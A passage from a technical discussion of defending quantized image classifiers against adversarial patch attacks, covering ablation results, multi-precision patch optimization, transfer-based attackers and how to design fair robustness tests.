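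Removing one penalty at a time gives some idea of how much each contributes to the defence. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 at 2 bits, LAVAN succeeded on 26.2% of images with the full defence, 37.6% without the gradient penalty and 55.9% without the feature penalty. The 55.9% figure may be unreliable, because the results without the feature penalty are identical for familiar and new patches at every bit-width on both datasets.

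Of the tested patch attacks, only PatchAttack adapted to the defended network, querying it to search for a patch. At 32 bits it fooled the defended ResNet-56 on 43.2% of images, compared with 32.4% for LAVAN, but its success rate fell to 20.7% at 2 bits. An attacker with the network's weights might succeed more often.

Guesmi and colleagues describe how to optimize a patch across precisions. Each step picks one of the active bit-widths, places the patch at a random position and follows the gradient through the shared weights. They present this as an option for training and for adaptive tests, but report no separate success rate for an attacker who uses it. Measuring that rate would take little new code, because the attacker would run the same procedure on the finished network, with its weights fixed, and try the patch at each precision.

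### Choosing the attacker for a test

Defenders can reasonably consider attackers who rely on transfer alone. Bernhard and colleagues argue that an attacker may know a popular architecture but not how the developer implemented it, and would naturally try adversarial examples from the full-precision model. A direct attack with full access to the weights would overstate this attacker's chances. Bernhard and colleagues also see the ensemble as one of several layers of defence, much as cryptographic hardware combines different protections against physical attacks.

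The objection is that a defence has to work against attackers who know it exists, since they can change their method once it becomes common, while the device may stay in use for years. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one, because attacks designed for the combinations succeeded with little distortion. Some of those attacks also transferred to other defences, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which one the target uses. Bernhard and colleagues concede that their ensemble is useless against an attacker who knows the implementation details.

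The two positions are closer than they seem, because an attacker who relies on transfer can use surrogates at several precisions. Anyone who can train a full-precision surrogate can also train low-bit ones, and there are few likely bit-widths to try. Keeping the precision secret therefore protects a network much less than keeping the weights secret. Random switching is less vulnerable to this, because an attacker who knows every candidate bit-width still doesn't know which one the network will use next.

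A fair test would give the attacker public training data and knowledge of the defence, but not the defender's weights. It would compare a full-precision surrogate, an ensemble trained at several bit-widths and a QAA surrogate, using the same number of gradient computations for each. The attacker should also use these surrogates against an undefended network, because otherwise a surrogate that transfers better to every network would seem to be especially effective against the defence. Patch attacks should use the same patch size and range of positions for all three surrogates. For ensembles that can refuse, the results should list refusals separately from correct answers. For random switching, they should include repeated attempts with the same image.
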